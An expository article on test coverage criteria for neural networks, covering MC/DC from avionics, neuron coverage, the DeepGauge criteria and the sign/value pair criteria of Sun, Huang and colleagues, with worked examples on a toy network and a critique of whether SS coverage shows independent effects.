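# Concolic testing and coverage criteria for deep and recurrent neural networks

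## Background: software test coverage and neural networks

In software engineering, structural coverage measures how much of a program's internal structure a set of tests has exercised. Concolic testing generates such tests by alternating between running the program on a concrete input and solving constraints that describe the run, to find an input that takes a new path through the program. Structural coverage already helped engineers of aircraft software judge when they had tested enough, but there was no comparable measure for neural networks, which were being developed for cars and other safety-critical uses. Between 2018 and 2021, computer scientists at the universities of Oxford and Liverpool and at the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), a research agency of the UK Ministry of Defence, adapted both ideas to neural networks.

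### Test suites, oracles and coverage

A test suite is the finite set of inputs on which a tester runs a system. The tester also needs an oracle, a rule that decides whether each test passed or failed. For a sorting routine, a few lines of code can check that the output is in order and contains the same items as the input. An oracle is much harder to write for a system that labels photographs, because only a person looking at the picture can fully determine the right label.

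Neither the suite nor the oracle tells the tester when to stop, and nobody can run every possible input of a realistic program. A coverage criterion fills the gap with a list of requirements, such as "some test runs this line". Coverage is then the share of requirements that the suite meets. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*, write it for a set of requirements $R$ and a test suite $T$ as

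$$M(R,T) = \frac{|\{r \in R : T \text{ satisfies } r\}|}{|R|}$$

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017), which describes an early tool for testing neural networks by examining their internal workings, gives an example of why measuring code coverage is useful. A program misbehaves on only one of the roughly four billion possible 32-bit inputs, 0xdeadbeef. Random tests will almost certainly miss that input, but a coverage report will show that the faulty code never ran.

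Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) insist in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* that coverage is a measure and not a method of testing. In the practice they describe for aircraft software, engineers write tests from the requirements, run them, and only then check which code the tests did not execute. That code may reveal a gap in the tests or the requirements, or a function that nobody intended. Engineers who write tests from the code lose most of this benefit, because they cannot discover a feature that the programmer forgot to implement and they tend to accept whatever the code outputs as correct.

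### From statement coverage to MC/DC

Statement coverage, the weakest of the usual criteria, requires that every executable statement run at least once. Hayhurst and colleagues use two lines of code to show that a test can meet this criterion and still miss an error. The first line divides z by x if x > 1 and y = 0, and the second adds 1 to z if z = 2 or y > 1. The single test x = 2, y = 0, z = 4 runs every statement. If the programmer had mistakenly typed "or" instead of "and" in the first line, the same test would still run every statement and produce the same result.

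Stronger criteria cover the logic of a program's decisions. A decision is the whole true-or-false expression that determines which branch the program takes, and its conditions are the elementary comparisons inside it. Decision coverage requires that each decision come out both true and false, and condition coverage requires the same of each condition. Neither implies the other. For the decision "A or B", a test with only A true and a test with both false achieve decision coverage without varying B. A test with only A true and a test with only B true achieve condition coverage, but the decision is true both times. Tests that satisfy both criteria can still miss errors. A test with A and B both true and a test with both false satisfy the two criteria, but a program that mistakenly used "A and B" or just "A" would still pass.

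Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also requires the tests to show that each condition can change the outcome of the decision by itself. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) models its criteria for networks on MC/DC. It illustrates MC/DC with the decision ((a > 3) or (b = 0)) and (c ≠ 4), for which four tests are enough.

| Test | a > 3 | b = 0 | c ≠ 4 | Decision |
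|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | true | false | false |
| 2 | true | false | true | true |
| 3 | false | false | true | false |
| 4 | false | true | true | true |

Across tests 1 and 2, every condition and the decision take both values. But these tests do not distinguish the full decision from the condition c ≠ 4 alone, which is also false in test 1 and true in test 2. Test 3 does, since c ≠ 4 is true there while the decision is false. Tests 2 and 3 differ only in a > 3, tests 3 and 4 only in b = 0, and tests 1 and 4 only in c ≠ 4. The decision changes in each pair, which shows that each condition affects it independently.

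For a decision with n conditions, MC/DC generally needs at least n + 1 tests, while multiple condition coverage, which runs every combination, needs 2ⁿ. The saving is small for three conditions (four tests instead of eight) but grows quickly with n, and aircraft code contains some much longer expressions. Hayhurst and colleagues reproduce a count of about 20,000 logical expressions in the software of five airborne units from 1995. More than 16,000 had a single condition, and two had between 36 and 76. At 100 tests a second, running every combination of 36 conditions would take nearly 22 years, whereas MC/DC could in principle need only 37 tests.

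This trade-off explains why avionics guidance reserves MC/DC for the most critical software. DO-178B, for years the main route to US approval of airborne software, set coverage objectives by criticality: statement coverage for levels A to C, decision coverage for levels A and B, and MC/DC for level A alone. Level A is software whose anomalous behaviour could have catastrophic consequences. At that level, MC/DC is meant to provide most of the benefit of exhaustive testing with a number of tests that grows only in proportion to the number of conditions. DO-178C, the successor to DO-178B, kept the objective, and NASA's *SWE-219* requires 100% MC/DC for the safety-critical components of the agency's software. *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, by Hayhurst and Veerhusen, reports an industry survey in which many developers considered the requirement difficult and its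 cost exorbitant.

### A network as layers of weighted sums

A feedforward neural network computes its output in layers. The first layer holds the input, for instance the brightness of each pixel in an image. Each later layer takes its values from the layer before, and nothing flows backwards. Write $n_{k,l}$ for the $l$-th neuron of layer $k$. The neuron first forms a weighted sum

$$u_{k,l} = b_{k,l} + \sum_{h} w_{k-1,h,l}\, v_{k-1,h}$$

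where $v_{k-1,h}$ is the output of the $h$-th neuron in the previous layer, $w_{k-1,h,l}$ is the weight of the connection between the two neurons, and $b_{k,l}$ is a constant, the bias. In the hidden layers, those between input and output, the neuron then applies an activation function. The work on feedforward networks mostly assumes the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes positive values on unchanged and replaces negative ones by zero:

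$$v_{k,l} = \max(u_{k,l}, 0)$$

The output layer has one neuron per label, and the network assigns the label whose neuron has the largest value. Designers choose the arrangement of layers, and training sets the weights and biases.

A toy network from Sun and colleagues, for example, has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and all biases set to zero. The weights from the first input to the first hidden layer are 4, 0 and −1, and those from the second input are 1, −2 and 1. For the input (0, 1), the weighted sums are 1, −2 and 1, and after ReLU the layer outputs 1, 0 and 1. For the input (0, −1), the sums are −1, 2 and −1, and the outputs are 0, 2 and 0. So (0, 1) activates the first and third neurons, and (0, −1) activates only the second.

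An input's activation pattern is the set of ReLU neurons that are active for that input. As long as the pattern stays fixed, each ReLU either always copies its value or always outputs zero, so the network reduces to a linear function plus constants. All of its non-linearity comes from changes in the pattern. Sun, Wu and colleagues compare activation patterns to the execution paths of a program. Like paths, they are far too numerous to test one by one, since a network with 300 hidden neurons can have up to 2³⁰⁰ of them.

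### Why code coverage says little about a network

A neural network runs as ordinary software, so a tester could measure the coverage of its code. In the code shown in slides by Xiaowei Huang at the University of Liverpool, a loop adds up each neuron's weighted inputs, and a single "if" passes the sum on when it is greater than zero. The same few lines run for every neuron. In the slides' toy network, the input (0, 1) activates some neurons and leaves others inactive, so this one test runs every statement and takes the "if" both ways. The "if" has only one condition, so the test also achieves MC/DC for it.

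Pei and colleagues examined 15 networks, from digit classifiers to self-driving models. For most of them, one randomly picked input gave 100% code coverage but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons. Ten inputs were enough for full code coverage of all 15 networks.

Programmers write the rules of ordinary software, while a neural network learns its rules from data and stores them in its weights. Replacing every weight with a random number would ruin the network but hardly change the code coverage of a typical test suite. Sun, Huang and colleagues likewise argue that control flow cannot represent what a network has learned. Researchers therefore had to choose other elements to cover. Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test activates above a threshold, and Sun, Huang and colleagues used pairs of neurons in adjacent layers.

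### Adversarial examples and distances

Testing requires a definition of failure as well as something to count, and most of this literature uses the adversarial example. Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, define it by reference to a human judge. Given an input $x$ to which the network and the human give the same label, a second input $\hat{x}$ is an adversarial example if it lies within a distance $d$ of $x$ and the human still gives it that label but the network does not. In one of their examples, a network labels a picture of a green traffic light as red after a single pixel is changed. The definition does not require an adversary, so a chance disturbance of the image would also count.

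How near is near depends on the distance. Three are common in this work, each computed from the difference $x - \hat{x}$ entry by entry:

- L∞ (Chebyshev distance) is the largest change to any single entry.
- L0 (Hamming distance) is the number of entries that change at all.
- L2 (Euclidean distance) is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

The L0 and L∞ distances can rank the same two alterations to an image in opposite ways. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, uses greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels with values from 0 to 1. Changing one pixel of such an image by 0.5 gives an L0 distance of 1 and an L∞ distance of 0.5. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.01 gives an L0 distance of 784 and an L∞ distance of 0.01. The L2 distances are 0.5 and 0.28, respectively. A test generator that keeps L0 small will tend to produce images with a few conspicuous specks, while one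 that keeps L∞ small may alter the whole image faintly. Nobody has established which distance best matches human perception, and the choice probably depends on the problem.

### The proxy oracle

The ideal oracle is a person who labels every generated test, but this is far too slow. As a proxy, Sun, Huang and colleagues assume that a test near a correctly labelled input should get the same label. Given a finite set $X$ of correctly labelled inputs and a bound $b$, a new input $x'$ passes if some $x$ in $X$ satisfies $\|x - x'\|_p \le b$, where $p$ indicates the chosen distance, and the network gives $x$ and $x'$ the same label.

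This oracle is automatic and takes little computation, but it assumes that the true label never changes within the distance $b$. If $b$ is too large, a generated image may actually show a different digit, and the oracle will report a fault where there is none. If $b$ is too small, it will miss real faults. Sun, Huang and colleagues let the choice of $b$ depend on the problem and plot the number of adversarial examples found at each distance, so readers can at least apply a stricter bound.

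Read literally, their definition also counts any input far from every labelled one as a failure, even though nobody knows whether the network is wrong there. *testRNN*, a tool for recurrent networks (which process sequences step by step), discards such inputs (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2019). Its oracle is a set of L2 balls around the starting inputs, and only a misclassified test inside a ball counts as a fault. Either way, the oracle can only detect a lack of local robustness, so it will not reveal that a network misreads a whole type of scene absent from $X$.

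Pei and colleagues used a different oracle. They ran several networks trained for the same task and treated disagreement among them as a sign of error. This removes the need for labels but misses any mistake that all the networks share. The choice of oracle does not affect the coverage criteria, but it does affect the number of "bugs" found in an experiment. In most of the work by the Oxford, Liverpool and Dstl researchers, a bug means an adversarial example under the proxy.

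### Authors, dates and funding

Youcheng Sun, Xiaowei Huang and Daniel Kroening first circulated the MC/DC-style criteria in March 2018. James Sharp, Matthew Hill and Rob Ashmore, all of Dstl, joined them on the expanded paper, and the six published a journal version, *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2019).

Sun, Min Wu, Wenjie Ruan, Xiaowei Huang, Marta Kwiatkowska and Kroening followed with DeepConcolic, the concolic testing tool, later in 2018. Huang was at Liverpool and the others were at Oxford. Wei Huang, Sun, Sharp and Xiaowei Huang released testRNN in June 2019. A longer study of recurrent networks appeared as a preprint that November (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) and was later published as *Coverage-Guided Testing for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2022). Wei Huang is the first author of the recurrent-network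 papers, and Xiaowei Huang co-wrote every paper in the series.

Xiaowei Huang also led "Test Coverage Metrics for Artificial Intelligence", the project behind much of this work. Dstl funded it from 2018 to 2021, according to the University of Liverpool's *TCM* page. That page lists the DeepConcolic paper among the project's publications, although the paper acknowledges a UK research council grant and a scholarship. The MC/DC-style paper and the testRNN paper both state that they are overviews of research that the Ministry of Defence partly sponsored, and that their contents do not represent its views or policy.

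## Coverage of single neurons

### Two versions of neuron coverage

Pei and colleagues introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test activates, in 2017 along with their testing tool, DeepXplore. For a set of neurons $N$, a test suite $T$ and a threshold $t$,

$$NC(T,t) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \exists x \in T,\ out(n,x) > t\}|}{|N|}$$

where $out(n,x)$ is the output of neuron $n$ for input $x$. The formula in the DeepXplore paper has "for all" where this one has "there exists", which would require every test to activate the neuron. That is clearly a slip, since the paper's wording describes the version above, and Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, write the formula with "there exists".

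Researchers use two versions of the measure. The simpler one takes the outputs as they are and sets $t$ to zero, so a ReLU neuron counts as active whenever its weighted sum is positive. The other first rescales the outputs of each layer $L$, separately for each input, so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest 1:

$$scaled(n,x) = \frac{out(n,x) - \min_{m \in L} out(m,x)}{\max_{m \in L} out(m,x) - \min_{m \in L} out(m,x)}$$

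A neuron then counts as active if its scaled output exceeds $t$. Pei and colleagues used this version, with $t = 0.75$, when they compared neuron coverage with code coverage.

The choice of threshold can change measured coverage severalfold. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, give the example of a network with five hidden neurons and one output neuron. With the same scaled activations, coverage is 4/6 (67%) at $t = 0$ and 1/6 (17%) at $t = 0.75$. They describe the choice of threshold as an open issue in the early research and ran their own measurements at 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.75.

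Scaling also makes activations hard to compare between inputs, as Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018) objected in *DeepGauge*. Suppose a neuron outputs 2 for one image, when its layer's outputs range from 0 to 2, and 4 for another, when they range from 0 to 8. The scaled values are 1 and 0.5, so at a threshold of 0.75 only the first image covers the neuron, although the second produced twice the output.

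### DeepXplore's argument for the measure

Pei and colleagues assume that each neuron tends to extract its own feature of the input. If so, the number of neurons that a test suite activates indicates how many of the network's learned rules it has exercised. Code coverage does not measure this. With an activation threshold of 0.75, ten random inputs gave full code coverage but activated only 26–33% of the neurons in three handwritten-digit classifiers and 10–29% in six malware detectors. They activated less than 4% in three self-driving networks and at most 1.5% in three large classifiers of general photographs.

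Even a full test set could leave many neurons uncovered. The 10,000 MNIST test images covered 57.7% of the neurons in LeNet-1, 76.4% in LeNet-4 and 83.6% in LeNet-5. These digit classifiers have 52, 148 and 268 neurons, so 22, 35 and 44 neurons, respectively, did not exceed the threshold on any test image. The full test set of PDF files, however, covered every neuron in the PDF malware detectors.

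Pei and colleagues also tested whether different kinds of input activate different neurons. They ran 100 pairs of images of the same digit and 100 pairs of images of different digits through LeNet-5. An image activated about 84 neurons on average in both groups, but two images of the same digit shared an average of 74.2 active neurons, compared with 45.9 for two images of different digits. So a test suite with more kinds of digit should cover more neurons, at least while the suite is small.

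They also tested whether neuron coverage helps generate tests. DeepXplore alters an image in small steps to raise a score with two parts. The first part increases with disagreement among several networks that initially gave the image the same label, and the second increases with the output of a neuron that no test has yet activated. In three runs on MNIST, including the second part raised neuron coverage by just over one percentage point. It also increased the average distance between the generated images and their originals by 7–30% and reduced the number of images that caused disagreement by 10–14%.

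Pei and colleagues consider this trade-off worthwhile because a generator can inflate the number of failures by making tiny changes to an image that already fails. The larger distance, which they present as greater diversity, is measured from the original image. It therefore measures how much the tool altered images, not how much the altered images differed from one another.

One of their own examples shows a limit of neuron coverage. They imagine a classifier of cars and faces that has one neuron for "nose" and another for "red", and that mistakes a red-nosed clown for a car. Random testing would probably never include a clown. Neuron coverage does not require one either, because an ordinary face covers the first neuron and a red car covers the second. Only a criterion on combinations of neurons, such as the MC/DC-style criteria on pairs, could require an input that activates both.

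### Saturation by a few inputs

In March 2018, Sun and colleagues reported that a few training images achieved 100% neuron coverage and called the measure too coarse. According to *TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018), the same work found that 25 randomly selected MNIST test images covered close to 100% of a digit classifier's neurons. In *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, Sekhon and Fleming (2019) covered all of LeNet-1's neurons with only two inputs at a threshold of zero, because most inputs activate nearly all of them.

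Different activation thresholds mostly explain why 25 images could cover almost all neurons when 10,000 covered only 57.7% of those in LeNet-1. Sun and colleagues counted a neuron as active if its value before ReLU was positive, while the 57.7% figure counts neurons whose scaled output exceeded 0.75.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. If a random image activates a neuron with probability $p$, then $m$ independent images cover it with probability

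$$1 - (1-p)^m$$

If each image independently covers a neuron with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of 25 images covers it is over 99.9% for $p = 0.3$, 93% for $p = 0.1$ and 22% for $p = 0.01$. Many ReLU neurons are positive for a sizeable share of inputs, so a few images cover them. Far fewer images will make a given neuron one of the most active in its layer.

By the same formula, if even one image in a thousand pushed a neuron past the threshold, 10,000 images would almost certainly cover it. The 22 uncovered neurons in LeNet-1 must therefore pass 0.75 extremely rarely on ordinary digits, if at all. Ma and colleagues point out that neurons differ widely in the mean and spread of their outputs, so a threshold that suits one neuron may be almost impossible for another to reach. Low coverage at 0.75, such as the 57.7% here, may thus reflect the scale of the neurons' outputs more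 than gaps in the tests.

In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) measured the neuron coverage of full test sets at four thresholds. They tested ResNet20, which classifies small colour photographs, and TinyTaxiNet, which estimates an aircraft's position relative to the runway centre line.

| Network | t = 0 | t = 0.2 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 |
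|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 100% | 61.9% | 31.0% | 23.8% |
| LeNet-4 | 90.6% | 76.1% | 63.8% | 59.4% |
| LeNet-5 | 96.1% | 85.7% | 74.0% | 67.1% |
| ResNet20 | 100% | 100% | 99.2% | 14.0% |
| TinyTaxiNet | 67.7% | 67.7% | 61.8% | 52.9% |

Coverage depends on the network as well as the threshold. LeNet-1 has the highest coverage of the three LeNets at a threshold of zero and the lowest at every other threshold. Coverage of ResNet20 hardly changes up to 0.5 and then drops sharply. In TinyTaxiNet, about a third of the neurons were never active, even at a threshold of zero. Usman and colleagues suspect that its simulated test images lack variety, though neurons that no realistic image activates would produce the same figure. A coverage percentage is therefore hard to interpret without the threshold and the network, and a target such as "80% neuron coverage" would mean something different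 for each row of the table.

DeepXplore's results are consistent with neuron coverage saturating easily at a threshold of zero. With that default threshold, Pei and colleagues generated tests with 100% neuron coverage from nine MNIST seed images in under eight seconds. They excluded the fully connected layers, where some neurons were very hard to activate. Sekhon and Fleming, however, report an average of 30.5% for ten random inputs on the three LeNets at a threshold of zero, which is hard to reconcile with their own result for two inputs. The 30.5% is exactly the mean of DeepXplore's figures at a threshold of 0.75, so the stated threshold of zero is probably a mistake.

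A saturated measure cannot distinguish a varied suite from a narrow one. Usman and colleagues built suites of 800 MNIST images from one, two, three, five, seven or ten digits. At a threshold of zero, images of a single digit gave 100% coverage, so adding other digits could not increase it. At the three higher thresholds, coverage was highest with all ten digits. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) also gives an example in which images of the digit 1 alone saturate neuron coverage.

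### The DeepGauge refinements

Ma and colleagues replaced the common threshold with separate bounds for each neuron. They ran the training set through the network and recorded the lowest and highest output of each neuron $n$, $low_n$ and $high_n$. They called the interval between them the neuron's major function region and everything outside it the corner-case region. Errors can occur in either region, so they defined criteria for both.

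**k-multisection neuron coverage** divides $[low_n, high_n]$ into $k$ equal sections $S^n_1, \dots, S^n_k$ and counts those that the tests reach:

$$KMNC(T,k) = \frac{\sum_{n \in N} |\{S^n_i : \exists x \in T,\ out(n,x) \in S^n_i\}|}{k \times |N|}$$

It measures how thoroughly the tests explore each neuron's usual range.

**Neuron boundary coverage** and **strong neuron activation coverage** look for outputs beyond anything in training. Let $U$ be the set of neurons that some test pushes above $high_n$, and $D$ the set that some test pushes below $low_n$. Then

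$$NBC(T) = \frac{|U| + |D|}{2 \times |N|}, \qquad SNAC(T) = \frac{|U|}{|N|}$$

Strong activation coverage keeps only the upper side, because some research on interpreting networks suggested that unusually active neurons carry useful information.

**Top-k neuron coverage** is the share of neurons that have been among the $k$ most active in their layer for at least one test. With $top_k(x,i)$ for the $k$ most active neurons of layer $i$ on input $x$, and $l$ layers,

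$$TKNC(T,k) = \frac{\left|\bigcup_{x \in T} \bigcup_{1 \le i \le l} top_k(x,i)\right|}{|N|}$$

Top-k neuron coverage is meant to capture the neurons that dominate each layer, which Ma and colleagues take as indicators of the network's main functions. Unlike the other three criteria, it needs no bounds from the training data, because it compares neurons only with others in the same layer.

Suppose a neuron's outputs in training ranged from 0 to 2, and four tests produce 0.3, 0.4, 1.7 and 2.6. With $k = 4$, the first two outputs fall in the lowest section and the third in the highest, so the tests cover two of the four sections. The output 2.6 doesn't count towards k-multisection coverage because it is outside the training range, but it meets the strong activation requirement and one of the two boundary requirements. The first test alone satisfies plain neuron coverage with a threshold of zero.

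These criteria are harder to saturate, but the measured coverage still depends on a parameter. On the three LeNets, the MNIST test set covered 65–70% of the sections with $k = 1{,}000$ and 37–40% with $k = 10{,}000$. Usman and colleagues found that a tenth of the test set was enough to reach the maximum neuron coverage and top-k coverage on LeNet-5, while coverage under the three criteria that use training bounds rose more gradually.

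Odena and Goodfellow argued that boundary coverage would also be easy to complete with a few examples, because it treats neurons independently. Measurements on ordinary inputs do not support this. Full test sets reached at most 5.6% boundary coverage in the study by Usman and colleagues and at most 43.3% in the study by Ma and colleagues.

Complete boundary coverage may be impossible. If any training input leaves a ReLU neuron inactive, the neuron's lower bound is zero, and no input can take its output lower. Usman and colleagues report boundary coverage of 0.58% for LeNet-5, half the strong activation coverage of 1.16%, so no test went below any neuron's lower bound.

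Ma and colleagues added 10,000 adversarial examples to the 10,000 MNIST test images to show that the new criteria detect what neuron coverage misses. Neuron coverage hardly changed at any of four thresholds, but the new measures generally rose. With one of the four attack methods, strong activation coverage increased from 13.5% to 27.7% on LeNet-4 and from 14.9% to 23.5% on LeNet-5. They concluded that higher coverage may indicate a better chance of finding defects, but conceded that it does not guarantee finding new ones.

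However, the enlarged suites were twice the size of the original, and the experiment had no control suite with 10,000 extra ordinary images, so size could explain much of the increase. If training and test images come from the same distribution, the largest of a neuron's 70,000 outputs has a one-in-seven chance of belonging to one of the 10,000 test images. The expected strong activation coverage is therefore about 14%, very close to the original figures for LeNet-4 and LeNet-5. With 20,000 ordinary test images it would be 25%, about what the most effective attack achieved and more than the other three did. The comparison is rough because adversarial examples are altered copies of existing images, and the 14% estimate is too low for LeNet-1, which started at 38.5%.

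Researchers still use these criteria. *Fuzzing the brain* (2025), on stress-testing machine-learning models that control neurostimulation, uses coverage metrics that include neuron coverage and the four DeepGauge criteria defined above.

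## MC/DC-style coverage of neuron pairs

Neuron coverage and the DeepGauge criteria apply to individual neurons, while the MC/DC-style criteria apply to pairs, each made up of a neuron and one that it feeds in the next layer. Roughly, two tests cover a pair if both of its neurons change between the tests while the other neurons in the first neuron's layer do not. The main difficulty is defining what counts as a change.

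### Neurons as decisions and conditions

Sun and colleagues noticed that a neuron's weighted sum resembles a Boolean decision in MC/DC, because both combine several simpler values into one. They therefore treat each neuron $n_{k+1,j}$ as a decision and the neurons of layer $k$ as its conditions. A hidden neuron is usually both a decision with respect to the previous layer and a condition for every neuron in the next layer.

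Sun and colleagues also justified the criteria with research on visualising neural networks, which suggests that neurons in deeper layers represent more complex features, built from simpler features in the layer before. They concluded that a test suite should exercise the effects of simple features on complex ones as well as the presence of each feature, which is all that neuron coverage checks.

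However, the analogy is incomplete because a ReLU neuron can output any non-negative number, rather than just true or false like a Boolean condition, so "change" needs a definition.

### Sign changes and value changes

Let $u_{k,l}[x]$ be the weighted sum of neuron $n_{k,l}$ on input $x$, before ReLU. The neuron's sign is −1 if this sum is negative and +1 otherwise. Two tests $x_1$ and $x_2$ produce a sign change in the neuron, written $sc(n_{k,l},x_1,x_2)$, if its sign differs between them.

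A value change depends on a function $g$, which takes a neuron and two tests and returns true or false. It can set a minimum for the absolute change or for the relative change:

$$|u_{k,l}[x_1] - u_{k,l}[x_2]| \ge d \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{u_{k,l}[x_1]}{u_{k,l}[x_2]} > d \ \text{ or } \ \frac{u_{k,l}[x_1]}{u_{k,l}[x_2]} < \frac{1}{d}$$

The function $g$ can even leave out the first test and require only $u_{k,l}[x_2] > d$. Huang and colleagues say $g$ expresses the developer's intuition or knowledge about what makes a change significant. In their first experiments, Sun and colleagues required the decision neuron's value to grow by a factor of at least two for one criterion and at least five for another, and acknowledged that these choices were experimental. A coverage figure based on value changes is therefore hard to interpret without knowing $g$, just as neuron coverage is without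 knowing its threshold.

### The four criteria

Combining the two kinds of change gives four criteria. The first letter of each name refers to the condition neuron and the second to the decision neuron.

| Criterion | Condition neuron | Other neurons in its layer | Decision neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign (SS) | sign changes | signs stay the same | sign changes |
| Value-sign (VS) | value changes, sign stays the same | signs stay the same | sign changes |
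| Sign-value (SV) | sign changes | signs stay the same | value changes, sign stays the same |
| Value-value (VV) | value changes, sign stays the same | signs stay the same | value changes, sign stays the same |

Written out for SS coverage, the tests $x_1$ and $x_2$ cover the pair $(n_{k,i}, n_{k+1,j})$ if

$$sc(n_{k,i},x_1,x_2) \ \wedge \ \bigwedge_{l \ne i} \neg sc(n_{k,l},x_1,x_2) \ \wedge \ sc(n_{k+1,j},x_1,x_2)$$

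SS coverage of a test suite is the share of neuron pairs that some two of its tests cover in this way.

The toy network of Sun and colleagues from the background section can illustrate all four criteria. For an input $(a, b)$, the weighted sums in its two hidden layers are

$$\begin{aligned} u_{2,1} &= 4a + b & \qquad u_{3,1} &= 2v_{2,1} - 7v_{2,2} + v_{2,3} \\ u_{2,2} &= -2b & u_{3,2} &= 3v_{2,1} + 6v_{2,2} - 5v_{2,3} \\ u_{2,3} &= b - a & u_{3,3} &= -v_{2,1} + 4v_{2,2} + 9v_{2,3} \end{aligned}$$

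where each $v$ is the neuron's output after ReLU. The table gives the sums before ReLU for six inputs, one in each column.

| Neuron | (0.1, 0) | (0, −1) | (0, 1) | (0.1, 0.1) | (0.1, −0.1) | (0.1, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $n_{2,1}$ | 0.4 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| $n_{2,2}$ | 0 | 2 | −2 | −0.2 | 0.2 | −1 |
| $n_{2,3}$ | −0.1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| $n_{3,1}$ | 0.8 | −14 | 3 | 1 | −0.8 | 2.2 |
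| $n_{3,2}$ | 1.2 | 12 | −2 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| $n_{3,3}$ | −0.4 | 8 | 8 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 2.7 |

**SS coverage** is the closest to MC/DC. When the input changes from (0.1, 0) to (0, −1), $n_{2,1}$ goes from positive to negative, while $n_{2,2}$ and $n_{2,3}$ keep their signs. In the next layer, $n_{3,1}$ also goes from positive to negative, so the two inputs SS-cover the pair $(n_{2,1}, n_{3,1})$.

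**VS coverage** adds the case where a decision neuron changes sign but no condition neuron does. Between (0, 1) and (0.1, 0.1), all signs in the first hidden layer stay the same, but $n_{3,3}$ falls from 8 to −0.5. If $g$ counts the change in $n_{2,3}$ from 1 to 0 as a value change, the two inputs VS-cover $(n_{2,3}, n_{3,3})$.

**SV coverage** requires a large change in a decision neuron's value without a change in its sign. Sun and colleagues included it because a network's label depends on the values in its last hidden layer, so the label can change without any sign change there. When the input changes from (0, −1) to (0.1, −0.1), $n_{2,1}$ becomes active and $n_{3,2}$ falls from 12 to 2.1, a factor of about 5.7. If that factor satisfies $g$, the inputs SV-cover $(n_{2,1}, n_{3,2})$.

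**VV coverage** involves no sign change in either the condition layer or the decision neuron. Between (0, 1) and (0.1, 0.5), $n_{2,3}$ falls from 1 to 0.4 and $n_{3,3}$ from 8 to 2.7. Both changes would satisfy a function $g$ that requires a value to change by at least a factor of two.

In the first version of the work, VS and VV coverage were called distance-sign and distance-value coverage. They measured the change across the whole condition layer, so covering one pair also covered every other pair with the same decision neuron. The later definitions apply $g$ to a particular condition neuron, so each pair must be checked separately.

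### Whether SS coverage shows an independent effect

In the DeepConcolic paper, Sun and colleagues explain that the other neurons of the layer must keep their signs "to ensure that the change is independent". Keeping their signs does not ensure this, because a ReLU neuron that is active for both tests can change its output by any amount without changing its sign. The requirement would be enough for Boolean conditions, which cannot change without switching between true and false. It is also enough for ReLU neurons that are inactive for both tests, because they output zero both times.

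This happens in the SS example. The sum of $n_{3,1}$ is 2(0.4) − 7(0) + 0 = 0.8 for (0.1, 0) and 2(0) − 7(2) + 0 = −14 for (0, −1). Of the total fall of 14.8, $n_{2,1}$ accounts for 0.8, while $n_{2,2}$, which is treated as unchanged, accounts for 14, or about 95%.

Varying the two condition neurons separately shows which of them flipped the decision neuron. Each cell gives the sum of $n_{3,1}$, and $n_{2,3}$ is inactive throughout.

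| | $n_{2,2}$ outputs 0 | $n_{2,2}$ outputs 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $n_{2,1}$ outputs 0.4 | 0.8 | −13.2 |
| $n_{2,1}$ outputs 0 | 0 | −14 |

If $n_{2,2}$ had stayed at 0, $n_{3,1}$ would have fallen only to 0, which still has the sign +1. If $n_{2,2}$ had been 2 in both tests, $n_{3,1}$ would have been negative both times. The change in $n_{2,1}$ therefore does not flip the sign of $n_{3,1}$ at either value of $n_{2,2}$, but the change in $n_{2,2}$ flips it at both values of $n_{2,1}$. The two inputs meet the SS requirement for $(n_{2,1}, n_{3,1})$ without showing that $n_{2,1}$ can affect the sign of $n_{3,1}$ by itself, which is what MC/DC is meant to show.

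The left column depends on the rule that zero counts as positive. Replacing the first input with (0.1, −0.01) removes this dependence, since $n_{2,2}$ is then 0.02 and $n_{3,1}$ is 0.64. The change in $n_{2,1}$ would then be just enough to flip $n_{3,1}$, to −0.14, if $n_{2,2}$ were fixed at 0.02, but still not enough if $n_{2,2}$ were fixed at 2. The change in $n_{2,2}$ would still account for about 95% of the total fall in $n_{3,1}$.

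The problem would be clearer if the weight from $n_{2,1}$ to $n_{3,1}$ were 0 instead of 2 and $n_{3,1}$ had a bias of 1. Then $n_{2,1}$ could not affect $n_{3,1}$. Yet for the original inputs, the sum of $n_{3,1}$ would go from 1 to −13, and the two tests would still SS-cover the pair, because the definition places no condition on the weight between the neurons.

SV coverage has the same weakness. In the example above, $n_{3,2}$ falls from 12 to 2.1 as $n_{2,1}$ becomes active. But the weight between them is positive, so $n_{2,1}$ raises $n_{3,2}$ by 0.9. The fall comes from $n_{2,2}$, which drops from 2 to 0.2 and lowers $n_{3,2}$ by 10.8.

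The toy network can also produce a genuine independent effect. For both (2.5, −1) and (0, −1), $n_{2,2}$ outputs 2 and $n_{2,3}$ is inactive. Only $n_{2,1}$ changes its output, from 9 to 0, and $n_{3,1}$ goes from 4 to −14. This pair of tests and the earlier one count equally toward SS coverage. A stricter criterion could require the outputs of the other condition neurons to stay within a small tolerance, but more of its requirements would probably be impossible to meet.

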